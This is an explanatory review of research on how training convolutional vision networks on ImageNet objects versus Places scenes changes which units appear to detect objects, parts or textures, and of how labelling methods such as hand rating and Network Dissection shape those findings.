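# How training on ImageNet or Places365 shapes what a vision network appears to detect

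## The two datasets, the networks, and what it means for a unit to detect something

ImageNet and Places365 are two large collections of labelled photographs used to train image-recognition networks. ImageNet's labels name objects, such as a beagle or a bathtub, while Places365's labels name scenes, such as a kitchen or a coast. If two networks have the same design but one is trained on objects and the other on scenes, their internal components respond differently to the same photograph. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) compared such a pair in *Places*. A late layer of the object network had more components that responded to dogs and to people's heads, while the same layer of the scene network had more that responded to beds, chairs and buildings, even though the Places dataset has no label for beds.

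A reported difference between an ImageNet network and a Places network can come from the training or from how researchers describe the networks' components. To describe a component, researchers run a set of test images through the trained network, note which ones activate the component strongly, and choose a word for what those images share, such as "bed". With different test images or a different list of words, the same component may get a different name. The published comparisons, most of them from 2014 to 2022, mix the effects of training and description to varying degrees.

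### Photographs of things and photographs of places

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means ImageNet-1k, the subset used for a yearly competition. The full collection had 14,197,122 images by August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the subset has had the same 1,000 classes since 2012, with 1,281,167 training images and one label per image. The classes are an odd sample of the world. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and 120 of the 1,000 classes are now dog breeds. Components that respond to fur and muzzles are useful for telling 120 breeds apart, so we should expect ImageNet networks to have many of them.

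Places came out in 2014, when Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, argued that pictures of objects lack the variety a network needs for recognising scenes. (Bolei Zhou, then at MIT, is an author of most of the early papers on this subject, which is why the name keeps coming back.) They took a list of scene names from an older dataset, joined each name to adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", and fed the phrases to image search engines. Paid workers then confirmed or rejected each picture. Two subsets matter here:

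- Places205 has 2,448,873 training images in 205 scene classes.
- Places365, in its standard version, has 1,803,460 training images in 365 scene classes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, give 1.6 million instead, but the larger figure is the one in the dataset's own paper.

An object-centred photograph is a picture of a particular object. In the average ImageNet class, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark of everyday photographs. Object size varies widely between ImageNet classes, and the 537 classes with the smallest objects also average 24.1%. A scene-centred photograph shows a place and the many objects in it. One labelled "bedroom" might show a bed, a lamp, a window and some wall, none of which the label names. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) point out in *Places* that the place label stands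 in for a long list of objects and their positions, and that you can also infer from it what the objects are for, since a table in a kitchen is for preparing food and a table in a classroom is for taking notes.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, drew a prediction from this. The parts of an object sit in a tight arrangement, and there are many ways to carve a dog or a face into parts that would all serve for recognition. The parts of a scene are mostly objects, loosely arranged, and the same objects turn up in many scenes. A network that learns scenes therefore has a reason to develop components for whole objects. (It does, as the workers who labelled those components by hand found.)

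The distinction between ImageNet's objects and Places365's scenes is blurry. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from several of its classes, and some of those classes, such as lakeside and valley, are places. The same word can also mean different things in the two datasets. "Elevator" is an object in ImageNet, but in Places it can be the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the photographer stood.

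Even where the categories match, the photographs differ. In their 2014 dataset paper, Zhou and colleagues took 88 scene categories found in both Places and the full ImageNet, trained simple classifiers on each collection's pictures, and tested them on both. On Places pictures, the classifier trained on Places reached 54.2% accuracy and the one trained on ImageNet 44.6%. On ImageNet pictures, the ImageNet classifier did better, with 65.6% against 60.3%. The two datasets therefore differ in the kind of label, the framing and variety of the pictures, the number of classes, and the number of images per class. Comparing one network trained on each shows the combined effect of these differences, but not which of them caused it.

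### From photograph to class score

Nearly all the networks in question are convolutional. AlexNet, from 2012, is the standard early example, and the 2014 study of object detectors by Zhou and colleagues used its layout for both the object network and the scene network:

| Layer | Units | Values per unit for one image |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 |
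| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 1 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 1 |
| classifier | 1,000 objects or 205 scenes | 1 |

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Layer conv1 has 96 filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter over the photograph. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. The totals from one filter form a 55 × 55 grid called an activation map, with high values where the photograph resembles the filter's pattern.

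One filter and its map make up a channel, and *unit* here means one channel of a layer. Many papers say "neuron" for the same thing. A unit's *activation* is the value it gives, either at one place in the image or for the image as a whole. (Current usage is broader. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count as a unit anything that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted mix of several channels.)

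Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The conv2 filters run over all 96 shrunken maps at once, so they can respond to combinations of the patterns from the layer below, and later convolutional layers build on earlier ones in the same way. At each step, a single value depends on a larger patch of the photograph, from at most 19 pixels across in pool1 to at most 195 in pool5. After pool5, each unit in fc6 and fc7 takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and gives one number for the whole image instead of a map. The classifier turns the 4,096 numbers of fc7 into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

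The *penultimate layer* is the last layer of features before the classifier, which in AlexNet is fc7. Researchers generally use fc7 to transfer features to new tasks, but mostly don't use it to name units, because an fc7 unit has no map to lay over the photograph. Bau and colleagues compared networks at conv5, and the 2014 study used pool5, which has the same 256 units as conv5 but smaller maps. Both are two layers below fc7.

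ResNet, a later and much deeper design, has no such gap. Its last block of convolutions, called layer4 in the usual software, has 512 units in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The network averages each unit's map into one number and passes those numbers directly to the classifier, so Oikarinen and Weng (2022) call layer4 the second-to-last layer in *CLIP-Dissect*, which introduces a method for naming units automatically. Because layer4 is so close to the class scores, its units probably follow the training labels more closely than those in AlexNet's conv5, whichever dataset is used. This makes it risky to compare findings about the two layers.

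### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

A network trained *from scratch* starts with random weights, which training adjusts to reduce its errors on one dataset. The object network and the scene network of 2014 were both trained this way. The object network classified 57.4% of images correctly and the scene network 50.0%, but these figures aren't comparable because the first task had 1,000 classes and the second had 205. Because the starting weights are random, unit 15 in one network has no particular relation to unit 15 in the other, so researchers have to count kinds of units or compare whole layers.

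*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a trained network on a new dataset, usually with a fresh classifier for the new classes. The *pretraining source* is the dataset the network was first trained on. Units keep their numbers during fine-tuning, so one can compare unit 15 before and after. The alternative is to freeze the old weights and train only a new classifier on top. Researchers often prefer this when the new dataset is small, because fine-tuning a large network on few images can cause overfitting.

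*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) starts from the observation that first-layer filters are much the same for any collection of natural photographs, mostly striped edge patterns and blobs of colour, while the last layer has to depend on the classes. Features must change from general to specific somewhere in between. Differences between ImageNet and Places training should therefore appear mainly in the later layers, where most studies look.

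A network described as trained on Places may have been trained on ImageNet first, so its starting weights are worth checking. The 2016 dataset paper by Zhou and colleagues includes a ResNet-152 for Places365 that they fine-tuned, presumably from ImageNet weights, instead of training from scratch. Bau and colleagues also tested a ResNet-152 for Places365, but they describe all their supervised networks as trained from scratch. If the two are the same network, comparing it with an ImageNet ResNet is less clean than it looks, because both were probably trained on ImageNet.

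### What "this unit detects dogs" rests on

The claim that a unit detects dogs depends on the network's weights and on three things outside the network: the images someone ran through it, the list of words available to describe the unit, and the rule that picks a word from that list.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *probe dataset* for the images on which a method examines a trained network. Probe datasets vary a great deal in what they contain. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20K, two common probe datasets.

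The list of words is the *concept vocabulary*. Bau and colleagues used 1,197 concepts, while Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words by default. A unit that responds perfectly to something missing from the list gets a poor score or a second-best name. Sometimes the automatic label also differs from the one people give. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) show a conv4 unit that people described as "windows" and the automatic method matched to the texture "chequered", though neither label is obviously wrong.

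An invented unit shows how the pieces interact. Suppose its weights make it respond to fine white streaks, so that white fur activates it and so does falling water, and nothing else does. Now take two probe sets of 1,000 images. Set A has 120 dogs, 40 of them white, and 2 waterfalls. Set B has 5 dogs, 2 of them white, and 20 waterfalls. (The dog totals follow the real rates in Pascal and ADE20K; the other numbers are made up.) Here is how "dog" and "waterfall" score under three possible matching rules, the last of which is intersection over union, or IoU, the overlap measure behind the detector counts of Bau and colleagues:

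| Matching rule | Set A: dog | Set A: waterfall | Set B: dog | Set B: waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the activating images that show the concept | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Images with both, divided by images with either (IoU) | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Under the top rule, this is a dog unit on set A and a waterfall unit on set B, even though its weights are the same. Under the middle rule, it is a waterfall unit on both. The label also depends on the vocabulary. If "white dog" is added to the list, it beats "dog" on set A, with an IoU of 0.95 against 0.33. If "waterfall" is removed, "dog" wins on set B with an IoU of only 0.08.

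Oikarinen and colleagues use a smaller toy example to show that some rules also err in a predictable direction. Their unit responds to pets, and the probe set is two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rule that checks only whether the activating images fit the label gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score, so it allows labels that are too broad. The reverse rule, which checks only whether the images that fit the label activate the unit, gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" perfect scores, so it allows labels that are too narrow. Of the three rules in their example, only IoU scores "pet" above every other label. The older work asked people whether a unit's most activating images fit a label, which amounts to using the first rule and so can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

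The white-streak unit has a counterpart in a real network. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, the label for unit 15 in conv5 changed from white dogs to waterfalls. They used the same images, vocabulary and labeling rule before and after, so the weights must have changed, but we can't tell from the new label by how much. The unit may now respond to something quite different, or it may have responded to white streaks all along, and a small shift in the weights changed which label scored highest.

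For every comparison of ImageNet and Places networks, we need to ask what the pretraining source changed inside the network, and how much of the reported difference exists only in the description because of the images, words and rule chosen to examine it.

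## What people saw when they labelled the units by hand

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) was the earliest unit-by-unit comparison of an object network and a scene network, and it relied on people to label the units. It compared two AlexNets, one trained from scratch on ImageNet and the other on Places205. Zhou and colleagues collected the images that activated each unit most strongly and asked paid workers what those images had in common. The workers answered in their own words, so their answers weren't restricted to a fixed list of concepts, but they still depended on which images were shown.

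The two networks' accuracy at classifying scenes had already given reason to expect a difference between them. On the Places205 test images, a simple classifier trained on the ImageNet network's features reached 40.8%, while the scene network reached 50.0%. The ImageNet network's features contain less of the information that distinguishes scenes, or contain it in a form that is harder to use.

### Which photographs activate each layer

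Before turning to single units, Zhou and colleagues looked at whole layers. They mixed 100,000 object photographs from ImageNet's test set with 108,000 scene photographs from SUN, the older dataset whose scene names Places reused, and ran them all through both networks. For each layer they added up the activations over the whole image, took the 100 images with the largest totals, and counted how many came from ImageNet:

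| Layer | ImageNet network | Places network |
|---|---|---|
| pool2 | 55% | 47% |
| fc7 | 78% | 24% |

About 48% of the mix came from ImageNet, so a layer with no preference should score about 48%. Both networks are close to that at pool2, and the eight-point gap between them could easily be chance, since each figure is based on only 100 images. From conv4 onwards the networks clearly differ, and by fc7 they have opposite preferences.

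The early layers agree because training on any large collection of photographs produces similar early filters. In fc7, training adjusts the values until they separate the classes, such as dog breeds in the ImageNet network and kinds of room in the Places365 network. A photograph with few of the relevant features tends to produce smaller values.

The ImageNet network may respond more to the object photographs partly because they came from ImageNet, the collection it was trained on. Familiarity with the collection works less well as an explanation for the Places network, because Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates so that Places and SUN have no pictures in common. The Places network still leans towards SUN's scenes almost as far as the ImageNet network leans towards objects (24 points from an even split, against 30). The totals don't show which units are responsible, or what in the photographs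 they respond to.

### How much of the photograph affects a unit

Asking people to label a unit requires choosing which part of each photograph to show them. The network's layout gives only an upper limit on the size of the region that affects the unit, and in pool5 that limit is most of the picture. A patch that large would include many things that have nothing to do with the unit.

Zhou and colleagues measured the patch that matters, the unit's *receptive field*, by covering up bits of the image:

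1. Take the images that activate the unit most.
2. Copy each one about 5,000 times, with a small square of random pixels (11 × 11) in a different position each time.
3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the activation changes. A large change means the covered spot mattered.
4. Turn the changes into a map, centre it on the place where the unit was most active, and average the maps over the images.

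The measured fields are much smaller than the upper limit, especially in the later layers:

| Layer | Upper limit (pixels across) | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, later explained why. Suppose an image is a single row of pixels and each layer adds neighbouring pairs of values from the layer below. After four layers, one output depends on five pixels, but not equally, because the number of paths from each pixel to the output is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. With *n* layers, the width of the curve grows like √*n* while the upper limit grows like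 *n*, so the part that matters shrinks relative to the limit like 1/√*n*. In the table, the measured field falls from 94% of the limit at pool1 to 37% at pool5. The proof explains the direction of this trend but not the exact sizes, because it covers simplified stacks of layers and AlexNet also has pooling.

Units in the ImageNet and Places365 networks depend on patches of nearly the same size, so patch size doesn't explain why people describe the two networks' units differently.

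### Naming what sixty images share

With the receptive fields in hand, Zhou and colleagues could highlight the active region in each image. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the 60 highlighted images that activated a unit most. Each worker did three things:

- name the theme of the images, in free wording ("car", "blue", "vertical lines")
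- mark the images that didn't fit the theme
- assign the theme to one of six levels of abstraction: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces (road, grass), object parts (head, leg), objects, or scenes.

Zhou and colleagues added three images to which the unit responded very weakly, and workers had to mark these as misfits before they could submit. According to the group's 2017 follow-up, three people described each unit independently.

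A unit's *precision* is the share of its images that fit the theme. If 50 of the 60 images show lamps, the precision is 83%. For their main tallies, the researchers kept only units with precision above 75%, around 60% of the units in each layer.

In both networks, the early layers had mostly units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The differences between the networks were clearest in conv4 and pool5. The Places network had more units for objects and scenes, while the ImageNet network had more for simple elements, colours and object parts. Units for object parts peaked around conv4. It may seem odd at first that the Places network had more object units, because its training labels didn't include objects.

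The two networks also differed in which objects their units detected. In pool5, the Places network had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs, as one might expect from a dataset with 120 dog breeds.

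In the Places network, 115 of the 256 pool5 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units hadn't finished learning, or that the network also represents scenes through textures and parts. Their data are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues had a second group of people check the old descriptions of the Places network, and this group mostly agreed with them. The second group looked at the same kind of evidence as the first, 15 of the most activating image patches. In conv5, which has the same units as pool5, Bau and colleagues counted 194 of 256 units as interpretable, and the second group accepted 91% of the descriptions for those units. Agreement was lower in the earlier layers, between 76% and 83%. The later paper by Zhou and colleagues breaks the 194 down into 114 object units, 23 texture units, 21 scene units, 16 part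 units, 12 colour units and 8 material units.

### Why a network trained on scenes has object units

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the reasoning behind their prediction, which is that objects make up scenes just as parts make up objects. A network that must recognise 205 kinds of scene can use the same lamp unit for several of them.

To test whether the scene network uses objects, the researchers simplified photographs that it classified correctly, starting from SUN images in which people had outlined every object. At each step they removed the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, and they stopped when the network misclassified the image. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstores, and the paintings in 81% of the simplified art galleries. Size alone doesn't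 explain which objects remained, since walls take up a lot of most bedroom photographs and were usually removed early.

The test shows that the network's answer depends on the bed, but not that any single unit detects beds. Many units could each respond to only some aspect of a bed.

A second piece of evidence is which objects got units. Zhou and colleagues matched the workers' words to SUN's object names and counted the units for each object. The count had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in SUN, and 0.84 with how useful it is, measured as the number of scene types for which it is the single most informative object. A wall is common but does little to tell a bedroom from a living room, while a bed does a lot. The pattern fits the explanation well, although frequency and usefulness overlap and the study doesn't separate them.

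Later work tested the same idea by removing units instead of objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained on Places365. The full network told ski resorts from all other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Setting the four most important units of the last convolutional layer to zero lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed, falling from 53.3% to 52.6%. An automatic method labelled the four most important units snow, mountains, houses and trees.

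Removing a scene's own 20 most important units had the same effect for other scenes, leaving an average accuracy of 53.0%. Units that mattered to many scenes also tended to match their labels more closely, as we'd expect if the network builds scenes out of shared objects. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had found a milder effect from removing just one unit from a Places365 network. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but some scenes lost much more than others.

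If the explanation is right, object parts should matter more in the ImageNet network. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this without relying on raters. They used photographs in which people had marked 105 kinds of part, such as a cow's muzzle or a bicycle's wheel, and measured how well the best combination of units in a layer could find each part. The score is average precision, which is higher when more instances are found with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100. In the fifth convolutional layer, the ImageNet AlexNet averaged 23.2 and the Places AlexNet 18.1. The ImageNet network also scored higher in the third and fourth layers.

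This agrees with the hand labels, but the test probably favoured the ImageNet network. The researchers cropped every picture to a single object, usually an animal or a vehicle, and such crops look much more like ImageNet images than Places images. In a related ImageNet network that they had fine-tuned to locate objects, 40% of the units that mattered most for recognising an object responded to one of its parts, compared with 7% of all units. The ski resort result was similar, but with objects in scenes instead of parts of objects.

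Camera distance, rather than the kind of label, could largely explain why part units appeared in the network trained on objects and object units in the one trained on scenes. None of these experiments rules this out. The average ImageNet object fills 35.8% of its photograph, which is equivalent to a square about 134 pixels across in an input 224 pixels wide. A pool5 unit depends mainly on a patch about 70 pixels across, which covers little more than a quarter of the object. Such a patch can contain a muzzle or a wheel but seldom a whole dog or car. In a photograph of a street, a whole car fits easily. Testing this explanation would require training a network on object labels with small, distant objects.

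### What the most activating images leave out

The workers saw images from both kinds of collection, which gave them a fair chance of identifying both a dog unit and a lamp unit. They also used their own words, so they could name things that no researcher had thought to list. For the counts and correlations, however, the researchers matched those words to SUN's object names. The workers also saw only the 60 images that activated each unit most, about 0.03% of the pool. They therefore learned nothing about the unit's weaker activations, or about lamps that failed to activate the lamp unit.

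Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed how much this can matter. They used ImageNet's class labels in place of raters and looked at an fc6 unit in an ImageNet AlexNet. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. Its precision is 98%, so by the 2014 standard it is clearly a butterfly detector. But the network correctly classified 1,241 monarch images. The top 60 contain less than 5% of these, and 72 of the 1,241 didn't activate the unit at all.

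Gale and colleagues conclude that networks like this have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends on how strictly "detector" is defined. A unit that is highly active almost only for butterflies is informative even if it misses most of them. But it isn't a "butterfly detector" if that means a unit that is active whenever there is a butterfly.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a similar gap for parts. When people judged units of the fine-tuned network by looking at the ten images of each kind of object that activated them most, 59 of the 105 marked parts seemed to have a unit. When the researchers tested combinations of units on all the images, only 34 parts passed. The second test was also stricter about location, so the use of top images doesn't explain the whole difference.

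The kind of picture people are shown also affects what they see in a unit. Gale and colleagues generated artificial images designed to activate each unit as strongly as possible and asked people whether they showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of the conv5 units in the ImageNet AlexNet. Colours and textures didn't count, and the images often look strange, so this result doesn't directly contradict the 2014 figures. But someone who saw only these images would get a very different impression of the layer.

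Rating top images also accepts labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for the pet unit. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often this happens by adding random images to a unit's correct label until it covered twice as many, which should lower any sensible score. The top-image score (which they call recall, though the 2014 study calls it precision) didn't drop for any unit, while IoU dropped for 99.8% of them.

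This probably doesn't overturn the direction of the 2014 comparison. Both networks went through the same procedure, so a lenient test should inflate the counts for both. It could distort the comparison if it were more lenient towards objects than towards parts, and there is no way to check that from the study. Zhou and colleagues also tested the Places network's pool5 units on labelled objects across SUN, and many located their objects well, so at least some of the names apply beyond the top images. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found an aeroplane unit in their scene network that, with a simple threshold, separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

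Using only one network per dataset is another weakness, because a different random start might have given different units. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this in 2017 by training three more AlexNets on Places205 from new random weights. They counted the detectors automatically and found similar numbers in each network. This makes it less likely that the Places result was a fluke, but it doesn't repeat the hand labelling.

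Researchers continued to ask people for free descriptions, later for some 20,000 units, and the practice of showing only the top images has continued too. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still judges a unit by its 20 most activating images, but uses the language model GPT-5.4 instead of human raters. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead drew images from the whole range of a unit's activations, favouring those most likely to affect the result, and asked people only whether the label's concept was present.

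Oikarinen and colleagues also found that Mechanical Turk workers get such questions wrong about 13% of the time. If the workers of 2014 rejected fitting images and accepted unfitting ones at that rate, a unit whose images truly fit its theme 80% of the time would score 72% on average and fall below the cut-off. The 2014 tallies may therefore have excluded some good units and included some doubtful ones. The new method could determine how many, but they applied it to two networks that were both trained on ImageNet.

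## Counting detectors with labelled images

People can label the 256 units of an AlexNet layer by hand, but the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 has 2,048. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced most of the human work with a calculation called Network Dissection. It compares the regions where a unit is active with outlines that people have already drawn around objects, parts and surfaces in a fixed collection of images. Every network gets the same images, labels and matching rule, so a difference in the number of detectors must come from the networks, although that difference might change with another collection of images.

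### How a unit gets its label

The image collection is called Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". It combines about 60,000 images from five older datasets:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE20K |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
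| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Assigned automatically |

The rows add up to 1,376 concepts, but Bau and colleagues report 1,197, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category. They merged synonyms and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, while the others mostly follow outlines.

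For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with large values have no advantage.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new points by interpolation, and mark every pixel where the value reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
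4. Compare the mask with each concept's labelled pixels, using the IoU formula below.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.
6. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector. This is the layer's number of unique detectors.

If *M* is the unit's mask in an image and *L* is the region labelled with the concept, then

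IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

where the bars mean "number of pixels in" and the sums run over images. The sums skip images that have no labels in the concept's category. For example, a close-up from the texture dataset has no object outlines, so it plays no part in the score for "lamp".

Suppose 1,000 images have 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million in total. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of them, which is 50,000 pixels. Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, 20,000 of which are also in the mask. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 110,000, or about 0.18. The unit is a lamp detector, even though it misses three quarters of the lamp pixels and more than half of its mask lies on other things.

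Bau and colleagues checked the labels for units in a Places205 AlexNet by asking people whether each label described the images that activated the unit most. They used only units that people had already found interpretable. In conv5, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the handwritten ones. In conv1, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. In a longer account, Zhou and colleagues report the conv5 result by category. People accepted 75% of the labels for object units and 39% for texture units. Counts of object detectors are therefore more trustworthy than counts of texture detectors.

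### Concepts that are too large or too rare to pass

The overlap can't be larger than the unit's mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept's labelled region. Therefore

IoU ≤ (unit area) / (concept area).

A unit that responds only to walls can still fail the 0.04 cut-off if its mask covers too little of them. If walls cover 1.5 million pixels in the same 1,000 images, and all 50,000 pixels of the unit's mask lie on walls, the IoU is 50,000 / 1,500,000, or 0.033.

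With the mask fixed at 0.5% of the pixels, any concept that covers more than 12.5% of them is out of reach. There is a lower limit too, because the IoU also can't exceed the concept's area divided by the unit's. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass even if the unit finds every instance. (Both limits shift somewhat from category to category, because of the skipped images.)

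The eleven colours share all the pixels between them, so an average colour covers about 9% and can score at most 0.055 at the 0.5% threshold. A threshold this strict favours small, specific things. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that loosening it gave more units labels for colours and textures. For example, a painting unit and a horse unit both became "brown" units when the mask was large enough.

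These limits probably affect the two kinds of network differently. Walls, floors and buildings take up much of a typical scene, so the upper limit may hide some units in Places networks. The lower limit is more likely to hide units in ImageNet networks, because many ImageNet classes are animals or objects that seldom appear in Broden.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient for concepts of a suitable size. If the concept and the mask have equal areas, an overlap of 8% of that area is enough to pass. Some units score far higher, such as a train unit in a Places365 ResNet that Bau and colleagues show with an IoU of 0.293. They also report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

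In 2020, Gale and colleagues tested what a passing score is worth, using "bus" units from one late layer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional design. Network Dissection had found 17 of these in the Places365 version and 25 in the ImageNet version. Gale and colleagues showed them 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses, and looked at the 100 photographs that activated each unit most:

| Network and unit | IoU for "bus" in Broden | Buses among the top 100 ImageNet photographs |
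|---|---|---|
| Places365, highest IoU | 0.17 | 27 |
| ImageNet, highest IoU | 0.11 | 0 |
| ImageNet, most buses in the top 100 | 0.08 | 58 |

Every bus unit responded more strongly, on average, to buses than to other things, so the labels have some basis. But the ImageNet network's best bus detector by IoU had no buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most. A Network Dissection label means that the unit's most active regions overlap with that concept more than with any other concept listed in Broden, which is a weaker claim than most people would understand by "bus detector".

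A low cut-off and a particular set of images are enough to produce results like these. The IoU formula, which did well in the 2025 tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, isn't the main fault.

### The counts for ImageNet and Places

The clearest figures come from a short workshop paper of 2017. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks. The last column here is their total divided by their unique count:

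| Network | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

AlexNet trained on Places has 65% more object detectors than AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and its detectors cover almost twice as many kinds of object.

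The ResNet trained on ImageNet has 11% more object detectors than the one trained on Places, but the Places network detects 12% more kinds of object. Zhou and colleagues write that with the same architecture, more object detectors emerge in the scene network. For the ResNets, this is true only of unique detectors, which count each kind of object once.

Dogs probably explain much of the difference, because they have the most detectors of any object in both ImageNet networks. The scale on the published chart goes up to 150 detectors per object for the ImageNet ResNet, but only to about 50 for the Places ResNet. If over a hundred units detect dogs, they all add to the total but raise the unique count by only one. In the Places networks, the most common detectors are for water in AlexNet and aeroplanes in ResNet.

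The ResNet comparison is also less certain than the AlexNet one because the Places ResNet may have started from ImageNet weights.

Bau and colleagues report the same ranking by unique detectors of all categories, with Places365 first, Places205 second and ImageNet last. Among architectures, Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking is harder to interpret because the layers differ so much in size. VGG has the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. When the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of conv5 units to 768, they found many more unique detectors, although accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Increasing the number of units to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more concepts. Layer size does not complicate comparisons between ImageNet and Places within one architecture,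 because both networks have the same number of units.

A layer with a higher detector count isn't necessarily more useful. Bau and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer of many networks to recognise human actions, such as walking a dog. Networks with more unique object detectors generally did better, but the ImageNet ResNet-152 did best, even though it has fewer of them than its Places counterpart. Bau and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether the detected concepts suit the new task.

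### What the count measures

Bau and colleagues asked whether individual units are easier to interpret than mixtures of units. A layer's 256 values at one position form a point in a 256-dimensional space, with each unit as one axis. Earlier work had suggested that a random direction in this space, which mixes many units, is as easy to interpret as a single unit. If so, labelling individual units would make little sense, since any mixture of them would work as well.

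To test this, they applied a random rotation to conv5 of a Places205 AlexNet. Each new unit is then a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. If there were only two units, one for lamps and one for beds, a rotation by 45 degrees would give one new unit that responds to both objects and another that measures the difference between the two old activations. The rotation loses no information about lamps and beds, since rotating back would recover the old activations exactly.

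After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This is strong evidence that training at least partly aligns concepts with individual units. In a later test, ten random rotations reduced the count in both a Places365 and an ImageNet AlexNet. The drop was larger for Places365, which had more detectors to begin with.

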